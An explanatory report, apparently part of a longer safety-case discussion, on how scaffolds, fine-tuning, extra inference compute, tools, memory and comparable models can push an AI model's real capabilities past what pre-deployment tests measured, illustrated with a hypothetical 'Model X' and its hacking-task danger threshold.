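The right size for a safety margin depends on how much users can improve a model's performance without changing its weights. Measured gains range from undetectable to 80 percentage points. Much of this variation comes from the type of task and the quality of the original testing.

### Measuring a gain

To measure the gain from an enhancement, a tester keeps the weights fixed, changes only that enhancement and reruns the same tasks. If several things change at once, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. In February 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for a coding benchmark at the same time. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and testers usually cap how many it can use.) Scores improved significantly, according to Epoch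 AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, but the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the scaffold.

The tester should also report the uncertainty. Suppose a new scaffold helps Model X solve 12 tasks that it previously failed, but makes it fail 4 that it previously solved. Its score on the 100 tasks rises from 25% to 33%, though some of that may be luck. If *b* is the number of newly solved tasks, *c* the number of newly failed ones and *n* the total, the standard error of the gain is

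√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

which comes to 3.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the gain therefore runs from roughly 0 to 16 points, and a 16-point gain would take Model X past its danger level of 40%. More tasks, or several runs of each task, would narrow the interval.

The claim about Model X concerns an attacker with a $1,000 budget, so a scaffold that doubled the score at $5,000 per attempt would not make the claim false.

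### Compute-equivalent gain

Eight points on one test may represent more progress than eight points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. Take a model trained with an amount of computation *C*, and measure its score with the enhancement. Then estimate *C*′, the training computation that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is

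*C*′ / *C*

Davidson and colleagues' analysis of Toolformer shows how the conversion works. Toolformer was a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computation as the model's original training. Toolformer beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. They estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much computation to train, so the compute-equivalent gain on those tests was more than 20.

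"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (Davidson et al., 2023) expresses the gain from an enhancement as the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve performance by the same amount. Most of the enhancements it surveyed had a gain above 5. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks and made each answer about 10 times as expensive. Having a second model choose the best of 100 solutions gave a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics test, at 200 times the running cost.

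An enhancement with a gain of 20 would exceed Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's old sixfold buffers, but only on the tasks it helps with. A calculator, for example, only helps with arithmetic, whereas extra training improves a model at almost everything. Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on results from other papers, often comparing models from different families, and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. The models they covered were far weaker than today's, and developers now build several of these techniques into their products.

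### Scaffolds

METR (2024) measured scaffold gains directly by testing agents built on GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including repairing servers and answering questions with a web browser. OpenAI's own post-training had raised the success rate by 26 percentage points, but it changed the weights, so it doesn't count as a gain on a fixed model. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a reward model that chose the best of eight possible actions at every step. Together these raised the success rate by 8 points, from 30% to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a competently fine-tuned model dramatically more capable, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

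Outsiders have since found much larger gains on some tests. In November 2025 Poetiq announced a new record on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find much easier than AI models do. Poetiq was a six-person startup that had trained no model of its own, according to Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google’s Gemini 3*. It had put Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a refinement loop, a scaffold that repeatedly proposes an answer, checks it and tries to improve it. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the test, verified that the score rose from 31% to 54%. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reported that Google's own Deep Think mode had scored 45% and cost $77 per puzzle, compared with $31 for Poetiq's system.

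Poetiq therefore scored higher with Gemini 3 than Google had, for less than half the price. But the plain model cost $0.81 per puzzle, so much of Poetiq's 23-point gain over it may have come from spending 38 times as much on computation. The puzzles also suit this method because each comes with worked examples that the scaffold can use to check an answer. ARC Prize noted that, at the time, such scaffolds worked only in particular domains.

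The largest gains are on ARC-AGI-3, in which models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. OpenAI found that the official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record of the game grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting messages, used compaction, in which the model summarises earlier material. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

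OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra with and without the two features on non-public games and found an even bigger difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at maximum reasoning effort, the features raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% and cut the total cost from about $26,000 to $17,000. At low effort, they raised the score from 17.5% to 98.0%.

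These comparisons are unusually clean because they use the same weights and the same games. However, OpenAI already used both features in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, so in the formula for the inability claim, most of the gain counts as capability the original test missed, and only a little as capability added by later inventions. A safety test with the official scaffold would have badly underestimated what ordinary customers could do.

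Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for an open-source scaffold running Anthropic's Opus 5, compared with the model's official score of 30.16%. Strands used 25 games, apparently the public set. The comparison needs caution because the two scores probably come from different games.

For software work, good general-purpose scaffolds seem to perform about equally well. METR (2026) compared its own simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. It measured each model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than METR's scaffold did in 50.7% of the samples. Codex did so for GPT-5 in only 14.5%, so it may have been slightly worse.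 METR acknowledged that its versions of the two products were rough, and that people normally use them interactively rather than leaving them to work alone.

Switching scaffolds still changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, according to Epoch AI. The best explanation for all these results is that replacing a bad scaffold with a good one can add a great deal, while replacing one good general scaffold with another adds little. The developer of Model X tested it with a simple scaffold. If that scaffold dropped the model's reasoning between steps, the 15-point margin may not be real.

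Specialised systems may be an exception. Google built its flaw-finding agent, Big Sleep, specifically for security research. Goemans, Altman and colleagues note that several outside groups have also built systems that help find vulnerabilities. The discoveries made with these systems show that they work, but without before-and-after comparisons we can't tell how many points a similar scaffold would add to Model X's score.

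### Fine-tuning

In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the original model. One project used about 10% to fine-tune on carefully cleaned scientific text, and achieved a compute-equivalent gain of about 5 on science and engineering tests and more than 67 on mathematics. Fine-tuning might produce similar gains in a dangerous field with good specialised data, but a mathematics score is weak evidence for that.

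More recent evidence is also indirect. METR reported in April 2026 that a small amount of fine-tuning raised how often four models followed instructions about how to write their reasoning, from 2.9% to 8.8% on tasks unlike the training data. None of these studies measures how much fine-tuning a hosted model improves its performance on hacking or biological weapons tasks, which Model X's developer would need to know.

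The developer is well placed to test how much capability fine-tuning adds. Customers who fine-tune a hosted model must send the developer their training data, and the developer can inspect it, refuse the job and limit the training methods on offer. When METR tried to improve GPT-4 in 2024, OpenAI's service only let it train on example answers, and METR thought that full access to the weights might produce substantially stronger results. Model X's developer could fine-tune the model through its own public service, using data that an amateur could obtain, and repeat the 100 tasks. The result would show what customers could achieve, but it would not cover someone who stole the weights, because they could train the model without the service's limits.

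### Inference compute

The best evidence concerns inference compute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at AISI, gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than testers normally allow. In the main experiment, six models used the same simple scaffold on five benchmarks, with compaction and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. Each model tried every task five times with feedback on whether its answers were right and five times without. The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget from its usual level to the new limit.

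| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
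| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The two largest gains are very uncertain, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. The software gains are small partly because testers already allow large budgets. The HealthBench result is more surprising, since using more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference.

Performance on cyber tasks improves strongly with more inference compute. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed ten models' attempts at 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and found that none of the models had levelled off. They counted a model as levelled off if its improvement over the last doubling of the token budget, scaled to a tenfold increase, was below 1 percentage point.

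The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Five models tried it with up to 100 million tokens, and three were still improving at the limit. Sonnet 4.5 levelled off, apparently because it could not do the later steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the attack. An earlier version was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to go further with more. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, on the same attack and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Their performance rose with the logarithm of the computation used, with no sign of a plateau.

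A logarithmic relationship means that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points. Each further gain therefore costs more, but it may still be affordable. In tests that AISI ran with the security company Irregular, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, at the higher limit, an average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. An amateur with $1,000 could pay for about 100 average runs. This is a particular problem for claims about amateurs, because spending more on computation requires hardly any skill.

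The cyber tests told models when they had succeeded. That is fairly realistic for hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but it would be unrealistic in many other fields. On Humanity's Last Exam, being allowed to resubmit answers added 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when they weren't. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks extra computation helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by testing an exploit. A novice trying to grow a virus might wait weeks for a laboratory result, so gains from inference compute in cybersecurity are a poor guide to gains in biology.

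### What the routing paper's 82% measures

A much larger figure comes from research on routing, which means sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) claims in its subtitle that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. The researchers ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks. The best single model for each benchmark scored 82.4% on average.

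An ideal router that picks one model for each question and already knows every model's true chance of success would score an estimated 88.8%, with 54% fewer errors than the best single model. To get 82% fewer errors, all 21 models have to attempt every question ten times, and a free and perfect judge has to pick out a correct answer whenever there is one. The average score is then 95.2%.

The 82% figure is the average reduction in errors, not the share of performance that benchmarks failed to detect. A small gain near the top of the scale can be a large reduction in errors. On one Python test, for example, a rise from 97.4% to 100% counts as a 100% reduction. The average gain was about 13 percentage points, and the average cost rose 55-fold.

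A judge that always recognizes the right answer can greatly increase measured success. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, describes ten models that each have a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. A router that must choose one model before seeing any answers succeeds 10% of the time. If the models' successes are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, but a user benefits only if something can identify the right answer. For 11 open models on three real benchmarks, Chen estimated that choosing after seeing every answer beat an ideal choice of one model by only 0.4, 3.5 and 5.1 points.

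The 82% is even less informative about a single model with fixed weights, because the correct answers may have come from the other 20. The value of repeated attempts does carry over to Model X, because a hacker who can try 100 exploits and see which one works has something close to the perfect judge.

### Whether gains shrink or grow as models improve

The capability that outsiders can add is likely to shrink, because once a technique becomes well known, developers can build it into their models and products. METR's comparison of scaffolds fits this pattern, and ARC Prize predicted in 2025 that AI companies would eventually build general refinement methods into the services they sell.

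Stronger models may do more with complicated scaffolds and long runs, as Goemans, Altman and colleagues expect. The evidence is strongest for inference compute. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally reached higher scores at large inference budgets, because they could solve harder tasks and did so more reliably. AISI and Irregular likewise saw larger gains in newer models than in older ones. Until about November 2025, many models soon stopped improving as they were given more compute, because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes.

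Gains from simple prompts and loops are probably shrinking while gains from long runs are growing, at least on tasks where a model can check its own progress. The trend for complex scaffolds is less clear because METR tested general coding tools, not systems built for attacks, and the Astra result partly reflects a weak baseline.

Developers build techniques that improve one model into the next. A better scaffold may therefore add little to Model X's successor, but Model X itself hasn't changed, and its users can still adopt every technique built into the successor. Model X's developer should be wary of basing a margin on the gain measured on a newer model, since that gain may be too low for scaffolds and too high for inference compute.

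### Applying a measured gain to Model X

Suppose Model X scored 22% when it had used half its token budget and 25% when it had used all of it. If each further doubling also adds about 3 points, gaining the 15 points needed to reach the danger level will take five doublings, or 32 times the budget. If the developer's runs cost $2 per task, an attacker's would cost $64, and $1,000 would pay for 15 runs.

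Suppose somebody publishes a scaffold that adds 8 points, the gain METR measured in 2024. The remaining 7 points need only 2⅓ doublings, or about five times the original computation, compared with 32 times without the scaffold. Each run would cost about $10, and the attacker could afford 100 runs.

This estimate is rough. The curve might flatten, METR's 8 points came from different tasks and could have been luck, and the new scaffold might mostly solve tasks that extra tokens would have solved anyway. It makes more sense for the developer to test the combination than to argue about whether the gains add up. Running all 100 tasks once with the new scaffold at $10 each would cost about $1,000, and even five repeats would be cheap for a company that can train such a model.

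### Public and private signs of a gain

Capability gains from scaffolds are the easiest to notice because the people who build scaffolds often want credit. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists outsiders' scaffolds with their scores, costs and dates. One called Tycho, dated 29 July 2026, scored 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games for $2,986. Verification can also be quick. ARC Prize confirmed Poetiq's score within three weeks of the announcement.

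Code repositories are more useful to a developer than scores, because the developer can run the same scaffold on its own model. Poetiq and Strands both published their code. Research papers may give even earlier warning. Strands built its scaffold on PRO-LONG, a published method that keeps a game's history in a log the agent can search. Someone who followed that research could have tried the method on a deployed model before Strands announced its score.

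Sometimes a score is published without the method. Strands reports that NVIDIA also reached 100% with Opus 5, and presents its own open code as the key difference between the two. From a result like this, Model X's developer can learn that a large gain may be possible, but not how to reproduce it. Criminals and intelligence agencies will usually publish neither the score nor the method. Outsiders also can't see fine-tuning on a hosted model, although the developer can.

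Extra inference compute may leave no public trace, since a user can raise a token limit without developing a new method to publish. The developer of a hosted model can check its usage records for unusually long runs. It can also measure in advance how quickly the model's score rises with the token budget, so gains from inference compute are easier to anticipate than those from scaffolds or fine-tuning.

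Any of these signals can fail once models solve nearly everything in a test. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI's researchers said that without the token cap, success rates on one set of cyber tasks would be too high to estimate models' time horizons reliably.

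## How new tools and access change what was tested

A scaffold helps a model make better use of the tools and access it already has, while a browser or a laboratory robot lets it do new things. A test run without such a tool is a poor guide to what the model can do with it. An evaluation result therefore describes a model together with the tools and access it had during the test. For example, Model X's 25% is its score with a code runner and no internet access.

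*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, distinguishes a system's contextual capabilities, which are what it can do with its current affordances, from its reachable capabilities, which also include what it could do with further affordances it can get for itself. In the paper's example, a model that can't add two six-digit numbers unaided may manage it with a browser, because it can find an online calculator. A claim that a model lacks a capability has to cover its reachable capabilities, so a new affordance can matter more than its own function suggests if it leads to others.

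### Web access and code execution

A model can use information it did not learn in training, so testers who keep it offline can badly underestimate what it can do. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dual-use biology from a training set and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models lacked the removed knowledge, and fine-tuning on 300 million tokens largely failed to restore it. But they did well on 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers when the relevant abstract was included in the prompt.

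Each abstract contained the answer, so the experiment measures how much a perfect search would help, and a real browser would help less. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that if harmful information is that easy to find, a person could find it without the model. This objection seems weaker for hacking, because an agent could look up unfamiliar software during an attack much faster than an amateur could.

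A code runner undermines a different assumption, that the model can only describe an action and a person has to carry it out. Model X's testers gave it a code runner, but one with internet access is a far more general tool. Stein (2026) notes in *How are AI agents used?* that ChatGPT can access a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login details, or by running code with the right access tokens. Even if a developer decides not to offer a particular tool, users may get the same access through code.

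### Connectors

A connector links a model to an outside service, such as a mailbox or a company database. The dominant open standard for connectors is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers the model tools and runs whichever one the model calls. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a server on a user's computer runs with that user's permissions, so it may be able to open or change anything the user can.

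Because of connectors, a developer can't assume it knows which tools its model will have. Stein, who works at AISI and the University of Oxford, counted 177,436 tools on public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Judging by downloads, the share of use that went to "action" tools, which change something rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65%. A test in which the model could only look things up would have become less realistic over that period.

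More connectors do not always make a model more capable. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) explains that existing implementations put the tools' descriptions and outputs into the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can handle at once. With enough tools, the model can run out of space before it finishes the task. In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026), completion rates rose for all four models, by up to 12 percentage points, when the models received the available tools sorted into categories instead of in a flat list. But an attacker can avoid crowding the context window by connecting only the useful tools, so a developer shouldn't count on crowding to keep *P* down.

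### Memory and learning during use

A test in which the model starts every task with no memory of earlier ones matches deployment only if the deployed model starts that way too. With long-term memory, a model could keep notes on a failed break-in and try something else a week later, which would help an attacker who has several weeks. OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 scores nearly tripled when the model kept its earlier reasoning and summaries. This suggests that notes can help a lot within one task, but it does not show how much memory between tasks would add.

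Learning during use is a bigger problem because it changes the weights. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that a developer can delete a harmful document from a model's memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from its weights. In its hypothetical example, a coding assistant learns from legitimate security researchers and gradually gets better at exploiting software flaws, without anyone intending it. Such learning would change the function *s* itself in the formula for the inability claim.

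Goemans, Altman and colleagues note that models often lose old skills as they learn new ones, and that they could lose their safety training in the same way. This would weaken an argument based on refusals more than it would weaken an inability claim.

For models that keep learning after release, a January 2026 essay from Oxford AIGI suggests limiting how far the model may drift from the tested version, re-testing it automatically if it exceeds the limit, and logging what it learns. None of these methods is fully developed, and the essay does not measure how quickly a model would drift. It describes such continual learning as still some way off for frontier models. A developer that introduced continual learning could at least save a copy of the model every few weeks and test that.

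### Teams of agents

A test of a single agent doesn't cover an attacker who uses several. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) counts the ability to prompt other AI systems as an affordance, like internet access. Agents with this ability could divide up an attack and check each other's work, but they could also get in each other's way. Goemans, Altman and colleagues discuss such interactions but do not measure how much more a team can do than a single agent.

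A fair comparison uses the same total computation on both sides. If ten copies of Model X with a million tokens each beat one copy with a million tokens, the extra nine million tokens might explain the whole difference. The developer should compare the ten copies with one copy that has ten million tokens.

### Biological tools and automated laboratories

Many biosecurity tests assume that the model gives advice while a person runs the specialist software and does the laboratory work. Agents can now run some of that software and do some of the laboratory work.

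*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 models could propose harmful changes to proteins, first unaided and then with six biological design tools and up to four rounds of revision. The researchers scored the proposals against existing laboratory measurements, so nobody had to make anything dangerous. Without tools, 21.4% of the proposals ranked among the most dangerous tenth of measured changes, about twice the share expected by chance. With tools, 23.5% did. The average risk score rose from 0.359 to 0.475 standard deviations above that of a typical change.

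These gains were modest and varied a lot between models. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra rounds of revision rather than the tools. A control experiment without tools gave results too noisy to separate the two effects.

Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* that earlier biosecurity assessments mostly tested language models and biological AI models separately. They divided a protein design project into a planning task and eight practical steps. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to complete each step perfectly at least once in ten attempts. Multiplying its success rates for the eight steps gives about a 3% chance of completing the whole project without a mistake. It planned better than human experts, scoring 0.88 to their 0.55, but was slightly worse at running the design software. Gemini 3 Pro is about a year old, so these results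 probably understate what the best models can do now.

Laboratory work has been an obstacle for novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an eight-week randomised trial with 153 participants, in which access to language models did not significantly improve completion of the full set of tasks. The researchers concluded that knowledge tests may overestimate how much models help with physical experiments. A developer could reasonably cite this result as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but only while users have to do the experiments by hand.

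Automation could change the trial's result. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found in *ABC-Bench* that every agent they tested was better than the median expert at writing code for liquid-handling robots. The Frontier Model Forum warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* that cloud laboratories, which customers can use remotely, could further reduce the expertise people need. Neither source shows that a novice with a robot would succeed where the novices in the trial failed. A developer that relies on the trial should therefore repeat it with automated equipment before connecting its model to a cloud laboratory.

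### Restricted data

Relying on a test also means assuming that the testers had materials as good as the attacker's. A government might have a list of undisclosed software flaws, data on non-public pathogens or a private network for practising attacks. Goemans, Altman and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training computation would. That finding doesn't establish how much classified files would improve a particular model.

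Companies can create similar differences between their customers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could let trusted users consult a database of dual-use knowledge and deny it to everyone else. The company would then need to make two inability claims about the same weights, or one claim that covered only users without the database.

### An inventory of affordances

A developer can track these changes by listing what the model could access during the test beside what it can access now. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the outside reviewers wanted a similar description that also covered where the company used the model, because "internal deployment" could have meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

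The table shows an invented inventory for Model X. A full version could take its rows from the US government taxonomy that Stein used, which lists 11 functions, including logging in to accounts, making phone calls and controlling physical equipment.

| Affordance | During the test | Six months after release | Who can see the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | None | The developer plans to add a browser | The developer |
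| Code execution | Isolated code runner | Unchanged | The developer |
| Connectors | None | Any MCP server that a user installs | Tool registries, if the server is public |
| Memory | Cleared after each task | Notes kept between sessions | The developer |
| Other agents | None | Customers can link several copies | Mostly the customers |
| Specialist tools | None | A public connector to a vulnerability scanner | Tool registries |
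| Restricted data | None | Unknown | Whoever holds the data |

In the first row, the browser affects the risk model because an amateur could use it to find instructions for attacking unfamiliar software. The developer therefore runs the 100 tasks before launch, with the original scaffold and with the best public one. It blocks websites that publish solutions to the challenges because the model might otherwise copy the answers.

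As in the earlier example, the browser appears safe with the original scaffold (33%) but takes Model X past its danger level with the public scaffold (42%). The developer can cancel the browser, restrict and retest it, or launch it and rely on safeguards instead of the inability claim. The inventory should record the decision, the date, the browser version and which customers will have it.

The version matters because a tool can improve while its name stays the same. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that the risks from capabilities a model gains through tools increase as the tools improve. If the vulnerability scanner in the table gets a major update, its row needs checking again, even if Model X's developer has changed nothing.

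### Who can see a change

A developer knows about its own products first, but others may offer a new affordance before it does. Stein found an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar that was published in December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool in April 2025, and OpenAI followed in August. A registry would have given a few months' warning of the official products. But December is the important date for an inability claim, because people could connect their models to the calendar from then on.

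Registries give only a rough picture of use. Stein could find download figures for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and a download does not show whether an agent used the tool. The figures also leave out servers that run remotely. Studies also differ on the basic make-up of the ecosystem. Stein classed 67% of tools as software-related, while Tang and colleagues found that 85% served fields other than developer tooling.

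Private connectors do not appear in any registry. Employees sometimes run agents on company computers without approval, which is the subject of *Detecting Shadow AI*, so even an employer may not know what its staff have connected. The developer of a hosted model might receive a private tool's description in the context window, but a vague one such as "run job" would not reveal what the tool controls. If the model runs on the user's own hardware, the developer receives nothing.

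### Which changes need a new test

One objection is that no developer could re-test its model with every new tool. Ten optional tools can be combined in 1,024 ways, and there are far more than ten. A single test with every tool switched on would not solve the problem, because the crowded context window might lower the model's score.

Arguably, only changes that affect a risk model need a new test. A calendar connector is unlikely to help an amateur find flaws in a power company's software, but a vulnerability scanner might. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) supports this approach. It recommends judging systems by what they can do rather than by their individual tools, and giving risky systems more scrutiny than others. The EU Code similarly requires an updated report only if a change in affordances is material. Sharkey and colleagues are stricter and want audits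 of any decision that expands a system's affordances.

Grouping similar tools would also reduce the work. Tang and colleagues found that 98.5% of MCP tools had at least one functional alternative, so a test with one good vulnerability scanner might cover many others. Comparable tools often differ greatly in complexity, so the developer should test the strongest in each group.

Sorting changes by risk makes the workload manageable, but somebody has to recognise in advance which tools add risk. That is fairly easy for a vulnerability scanner and much harder for a browser or a code runner, which people can use for almost anything. Developers should re-test whenever they add a general-purpose tool, even if nobody can yet describe how an attacker would use it.

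## What comparable models reveal about a deployed model

Model X's developer can also learn from tests of other companies' models. If a rival model of similar general ability turns out to be good at hacking, Model X may be better at hacking than its own tests showed, which makes the claim that it lacks this ability less certain. But an attacker who already has the rival model gains less from Model X, so less harm may follow if the claim is false.

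### One result, two uses

Suppose Model Y, an open-weight model with about the same general capability as Model X, scores 45% on the 100 hacking tasks with a new scaffold. Model X's developer tries the same scaffold, and Model X scores 42%, up from 25% before release. The danger level is 40%, so the inability claim is false. The developer then argues that nothing needs to change, because anyone can download Model Y and do slightly better.

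This may be a good argument, but it is about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already make possible. Let *B* be the best score an attacker could get without Model X, and *B*⁺ the best score with Model X as well. Model X's marginal contribution is

*B*⁺ − *B*

If *B* is 45% and Model X solves nothing that Model Y can't, the contribution is zero. If the two models together reach 50%, because each solves some tasks the other fails, the contribution is 5 points. *B* also has to be a score the attacker can get in practice. If Model Y were available only through a service that blocked most hacking requests, *B* might be far below 45%.

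A developer could also turn the inability claim into a claim about marginal risk, without saying so, by changing the comparison group. The 40% danger level comes from apprentices who had only internet search. If the developer repeated the study with apprentices who could also use Model Y, the danger level might rise to 60%, and Model X would fall below it again without having become less capable. That study would answer a reasonable question, but the safety case should state that the baseline now includes other AI models.

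### Why general ability is informative

Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. In their 2024 work on "observational scaling laws", Ruan and colleagues compared existing public models instead of training new ones, and found that a few general factors predict scores on many benchmarks. Capability indices use this pattern to give each model a single number. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI works out how hard each benchmark is from the scores of models that have taken several of them, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests.

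The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar method. On its scale, a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving a task. If all the tasks are equally hard, raising Model X's success rate from 25% to 40% would double its odds, which takes about 120 points (400 × log₁₀ 2). A comparison that can show only that two models are within about 100 points of each other is therefore too coarse to show whether Model X still has its margin.

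Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Correlations with the general index had a higher median, 0.90, but ranged from 0.46 to 0.96. The index also uses these same benchmarks as inputs.

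Epoch AI also warns that models released years apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test. A developer looking for comparable models will mostly consider ones of about the same age, and among those the correlation between test scores is probably weaker.

If hacking scores have a standard deviation σ across models, and their correlation with general ability is *r*, the typical error in predicting a hacking score from a general one is

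σ√(1 − *r*²)

If σ is 20 points, the typical error is about 14 points when *r* is 0.73 and 9 points when it is 0.90. These figures are only rough because they treat a rank correlation as an ordinary one. Suppose Model X's general ability predicts a score of 38% and it got 25%, a shortfall of 13 points. Even if nobody had made a mistake, about one model in six would fall at least that far short with a correlation of 0.73, and about one in fifteen with 0.90. In either case the developer should look for a fault in its testing, but the shortfall doesn't prove that there is one.

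### Where hacking scores depart from general scores

The table shows some of the percentages in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the other three are closed American models.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
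| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive (capture-the-flag) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All four models score within 5 points of each other on the science questions, but the gap between the best and the worst on ExploitBench is 36 points. The models would look interchangeable on the science scores alone. The comparison also depends on which of the two hacking tests is used, since GPT-5.5 does about as well as Mythos Preview on one and much worse on the other.

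Nearly saturated tests caused the same confusion in the debate about Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some people thought Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, partly because both models scored near the maximum on many available benchmarks. Harder tests then showed a large difference in their ability to build exploits.

A model's general score can overstate or understate a specific ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability, but similar to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking ability. Its general score would therefore have made it look about two months less advanced at hacking than it was.

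Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the opposite case. At launch, it was only 95 days behind the closed frontier in general ability, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most cyber-capable models did this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 did, however, complete The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts.

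Developers can widen these differences deliberately. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and training environments but kept its general coding skills. If Model X's developer filtered its data similarly, a low hacking score would be less suspicious, but a very low one would still need explaining, because general coding skills also help with hacking.

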